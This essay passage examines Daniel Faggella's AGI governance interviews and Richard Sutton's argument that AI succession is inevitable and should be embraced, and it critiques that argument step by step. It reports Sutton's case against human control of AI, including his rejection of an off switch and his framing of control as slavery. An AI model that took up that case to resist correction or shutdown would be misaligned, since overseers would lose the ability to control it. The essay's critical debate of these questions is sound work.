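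The phrase "under what conditions" in the definition leaves room for compromise that de Garis's yes-or-no vote does not. Faggella's grid similarly separates where people want to go from how they want to get there. De Garis would class Faggella as a Cosmist, and a Terran would see little reason to distinguish him from someone who wants AGI as fast as possible. On the grid, Faggella and that person share a destination but differ completely about method. Faggella could still work for years with a supporter of international limits on AI, even though they disagree about the destination.

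Faggella has sought out such people. In his podcast's AGI Governance series, he asks each guest the same questions. The page for *Mike Brown*, an early episode, lists them: how important governance is now on a scale of one to ten, what it should attempt, what it might look like, and what innovators and regulators should do. His guests have included Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. The Trajectory's *Andrea Miotti* is about a "human-first" future. In January 2025, according to The Trajectory's episode list, he released conversations with Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" on the arms race and with Eliezer Yudkowsky on augmenting humans as a safer path. That May he began a series on relations between the United States and China with *Jack Shanahan* (2025), an interview with a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

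People who disagree about whether anything should succeed humanity could probably coordinate for a while. A Terran and Faggella both have reason to fear a race, and both could support inspections and a slower pace without agreeing on why. They would run into trouble when someone proposed lifting the limits, because a Terran would need to trust the institution never to approve a successor, while Faggella would need to trust it not to forbid one forever.

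People would find it much harder to agree on steering than on transparency. Faggella wants humanity to decide "what it should turn itself into", and many people would answer that it should stay human. He also assumes that every species either dies out or evolves into something else, so in his view staying human could only delay one of those outcomes. A Terran who joined a body founded on that assumption would be helping to plan humanity's replacement. Coordination would be more likely to succeed if it began with inspections alone and left the long-term goals open, but Faggella's plan puts the goals first.

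Governments may not manage even that much. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, considers cooperation on AI close to impossible at present, partly because the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry, and thinks durable governance may emerge only after a crisis. Waiting for a crisis is a particularly bad plan for someone with Faggella's fears, since the crisis could be the war itself or an unworthy successor that nobody can switch off. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses.

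## Richard Sutton: succession without human control

Richard Sutton thinks nobody can prevent machines superior to humans, and that trying to control them would turn them into enemies. De Garis had expected people to go to war over whether to build them. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without needing to be shown the right answer. It acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to predict which actions will bring the most reward in the long run.

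Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for this work, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) profile *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, where he had worked with the game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

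### Slaves, citizens and successors

Sutton was already arguing against control in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. His slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, end with sharing power, which he called the hard problem. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery is wrong and fails in the long run, so people who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries.

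Sutton recommended acceptance. He expected AIs to compete and cooperate with us much as other people do, though with greater differences in power, and he thought society would need legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make this go well. He also thought conventional humans would inevitably become less important. His first piece of advice was "Lose your sense of entitlement", and his second was to include AIs in our circle of empathy.

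The same slides contain the clearest documented link between Sutton and Moravec. To show how fast computing was improving, Sutton reproduced a 1998 figure by Moravec and noted that the computer power $1,000 could buy doubled every 18 months. He used Moravec's evidence for the forecast, but this does not show that he also took the moral argument from Moravec. Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. In a July 2026 interview that Jin (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he mentioned 2040 again, as the industry's median estimate, and added that the estimate could be ten years too late or twenty too early.

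In 2023 he gave three talks on the subject within six weeks. The Korean blogger fishpoint reviews the first, a May keynote on the stories people tell about AI, in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. Sutton said people fear AI because strong tribes enslaved or slaughtered weak ones throughout human history, and they expect machines to do the same to them. He did not accept that people must therefore control AI so that it benefits only humans.

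In June he spoke at a University of Toronto conference, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who would have the authority to choose them. He thought people and AIs could live together peacefully with different goals, as people already do. Systems such as self-driving cars could remain tools, but he suggested treating some other AIs more like citizens.

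Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is true only if extermination has to be deliberate. Humans have driven many less intelligent species, including the dodo, to extinction without planning to, by hunting them or clearing the land they lived on.

The third talk, "AI Succession", was a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 7 July. Sutton told the audience not to fear or resist succession: "We should embrace it and prepare for it." *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) calls him a particularly egregious "collaborationist" and complains that he got a partnership at Keen Technologies instead of being shunned. But collaborating is wrong only if the other side's victory would be bad, and Sutton disputes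 that it would be.

### Four steps to inevitability

Sutton gave his fullest argument in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
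4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument.

The first is true, but countries can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Unlike superintelligence, though, those chemicals had affordable substitutes. Sutton made a stronger case in 2015, when he argued that AI has too much economic value, and too many independent actors pursuing it, for anyone to ban it successfully. That makes a ban very difficult, but not impossible.

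He was also less certain about the second step in 2015. On one slide, he asked whether AI, if possible, would inevitably happen. He answered "No", because people might destroy themselves first, and put the probability at about 90%. He doesn't need so strong a claim in any case, since engineers can build a powerful system without understanding how it works.

The third step is plausible. Nobody has given a good reason why human intelligence should be the maximum, and Patel pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo beat every human player and AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo. But whether researchers will stop is partly a matter of choice, so this step is no more certain than the first.

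The fourth is the weakest. Intelligence gave humans power over chimpanzees, but among humans the link is much weaker, and a country's leaders are rarely its most intelligent citizens. An AI would gain power for itself only if it had aims of its own and the freedom to pursue them. If it worked for people, its abilities would add to its owners' power. Sutton would reply that this is slavery and won't last. But he also wants people to grant some AIs autonomy, and doing so would help make his prediction come true.

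Even if all four steps hold, Sutton's argument allows for both a future run by augmented humans and one with no humans in it. He acknowledged to Patel that some outcomes would be good and others bad, but he didn't offer a test for telling them apart.

### From "will" to "should"

After arguing that succession will happen, Sutton said the remaining question was how people should feel about it, and he encouraged them to feel positive. His first reason was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so working out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities.

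Sutton then took "the point of view of the universe", which in his account passes through four great stages: dust, stars, life on planets and, now, designed entities. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child but cannot explain how its intelligence works. He argued that designers understand what they make, so they can change it in new ways and much faster. Eventually AIs would design other AIs, and there might be no replication at all.

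Sutton's own research weakens this contrast. In the 2015 slides he predicted that AI would probably come from "meta-design", in which engineers specify only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to data and computation. The engineers would understand how the system learns but not necessarily what it has learned, much as parents know more about a child's schooling than about the child's mind.

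A later stage is also not guaranteed to be better. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Sutton's description of superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad" and objects that evolution does not work for the good of any species. Evolution left humans with an appetite for sugar and fat that makes them ill when food is plentiful, and AIs too could suffer if they had to compete for survival. Sutton could answer that he is celebrating the end of replication, but machines that compete for resources are under selection whether they copy themselves or build one another, and his fourth step is about gaining resources.

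Last, he told Patel that we can choose to call AIs our offspring and be proud of them, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found it puzzling that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

These reasons are equally strong whether or not succession is inevitable. People sensibly write wills because they will die, without looking forward to death. In Shanghai, Sutton asked his audience both to embrace succession and to prepare for it. The four-step argument, if it works, is an excellent reason to prepare for succession, but it gives no reason to embrace it.

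### Children without an off switch

Moravec called the machines our children mainly to show that we could be proud of them. Sutton agrees, but he also uses the comparison to argue against controlling them. "When you have a child," he asked *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, "would you want a button" to turn them off if they did the wrong thing? The question appears in the extracts Slashdot published as *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

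Few parents would want the button, and they can manage without it because they have other safeguards. A child begins life weaker than its parents and spends years learning to live with other people. It grows up among people of roughly equal strength, and police and courts handle the cases where upbringing fails. An adult who turns violent can't make a million copies of himself. A superintelligent machine might escape every one of these safeguards.

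Patel accepted the comparison and used it to argue against Sutton in three ways. He first pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that if we knew the next generation would be Nazis, kinship would not make us comfortable about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, and that he thought the present situation "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Neither point answers the objection, because a person with no say in the current government can still object to a worse one.

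Patel then asked what kind of change Sutton had in mind, saying that a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to find out what the Bolsheviks planned before supporting them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future evolve in one's preferred way, since other people will prefer something else, which will lead to conflict. He advised people to work on their own lives and families, over which they have much more control.

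This is his best reply, because attempts to impose a single vision on humanity have often ended badly. But it applies equally to whoever builds the successor. A company that creates a superintelligence changes everyone's future without their consent, which is more aggressive than asking the company to wait.

Patel's third objection was that good parents don't decide that their son will be president, but do try to give him sound values in case he is, and he suggested doing the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents can teach honesty and a refusal to do harm without first settling what true morality is. Sutton didn't dispute this. He said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called that a very important point.

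Sutton has since moved a little closer to Patel's idea in practice. His nonprofit, the Openmind Research Institute, is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. Ordinary robots break when they experiment, so the project is building sturdier ones that can learn by trial and error for months. Jin reports that Sutton hopes people will treat robots as individuals with the potential to grow, and raise them with care until they join human society and serve it.

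The machines he wants would nevertheless inherit less from us than Moravec expected. Sutton told Patel that large language models, which learn from human text, only mimic people and will eventually be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. He regards even human culture as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. If he is right, the successors will be our offspring in that we made them, but they will take little from anything humans wrote or believed.

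*The Wall Street Journal* also asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought, "it would be OK". That condition is demanding, and he did not say it would ever be met. Still, his answer is hard to reconcile with what he had told Patel about voluntary change, because extermination is not voluntary.

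### Sutton on *The Trajectory*

Faggella had interviewed Sutton by then. The episode, *Richard Sutton* (2024), came out on 9 August as the second in the Worthy Successor series and runs for an hour and nineteen minutes. Its subtitle is "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". The only reading listed with it is Faggella's essay on the worthy successor, which he offers as background.

This meeting between the two men is documented, but Faggella didn't get his central idea from it, because he was already explaining the idea elsewhere by that May. Sutton's appearance on the podcast also doesn't mean he supports Faggella's standard.

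### Control and cooperation

Both men believe that humans have limited influence over what comes after them. Faggella concludes that people should use that influence to make sure their successor is worthy, and that they should agree on how to do so before anyone builds AGI. Sutton distrusts any attempt to decide the outcome. Amii describes him in a biography as a libertarian, and he applies much the same politics to machines. In a 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, *The future of AI*, he argued that with both people and AI "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety and seek decentralized cooperation".

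He also blames the spread of this fear on certain people and organisations that benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report on another of his keynotes. Some probably do benefit, but founders of AI companies also benefit when the public is relaxed, and neither fact shows how dangerous the machines are.

Sutton objects to control, but not to agreements. Countries that sign a treaty to inspect one another's laboratories are cooperating without needing a central authority to tell them to. In 2015 he asked for legal and political mechanisms to manage relations with AIs, which someone would have to negotiate. He should therefore have little objection to Faggella's proposals for student exchanges and shared standards.

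Sutton would find it harder to accept Faggella's global task force, which is supposed to deter reckless builders whether or not they have signed an agreement. But free societies also use force without consent, as when police stop a burglar, and few libertarians object to that. If the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, it is reasonable to use force against a laboratory that endangers everyone else. Sutton could still say that a world body with that much power would be more dangerous than the laboratory, and Faggella has voiced a similar worry.

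They also differ over secrecy. Sutton told reporters in July 2026 that he wants to understand intelligence and share that understanding with the world, with some patent protection in the short term, because he thinks openness makes misuse less likely. Faggella also wants transparency, but his purpose is to let inspectors see what laboratories are doing. Publishing the method would let many more people build a superintelligence, so inspectors would have far more laboratories to watch. It would also strengthen Sutton's first step.

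One remark to Patel suggests that Sutton sees the case for caution when a machine is at risk. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about distant places and then absorbs what they learn. He warned that the returning copies might carry viruses or "hidden goals", and that the AI could lose its mind if it took them in without checking them. Faggella has a very similar worry about humanity. If a superintelligence should examine its own copies before letting them change it, people have at least as much reason to examine a successor before giving it power over them.

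Faggella would first check whether a potential AI successor is conscious. The two traits he requires rule out a machine that outcompetes humanity at everything but feels nothing. Sutton's principles give less definite guidance. All four steps of his argument that succession is inevitable apply to the unfeeling machine. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and this machine would have great ability to do so. Sutton should therefore expect it to gain power as surely as a conscious one would.

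His moral case against control, however, depends on whether the machine can feel. He defines a slave as someone who works against their will, and a circle of empathy is meant for beings with feelings to empathise with. If a machine feels nothing, keeping it as a tool wrongs nobody, and Sutton could have no more moral objection to controlling it than to controlling a self-driving car. In the 2015 slides he compared reward in reinforcement learning to pleasure and pain, but a program can change its behaviour to increase a numerical reward without feeling either.

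Sutton has a reason to care whether machines are conscious, even though his forecast does not depend on it. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that humans are now the most interesting part of the universe and might one day lose that position. If they lost it to machines that felt nothing, and humans then died out, nobody would be left to find the universe interesting.
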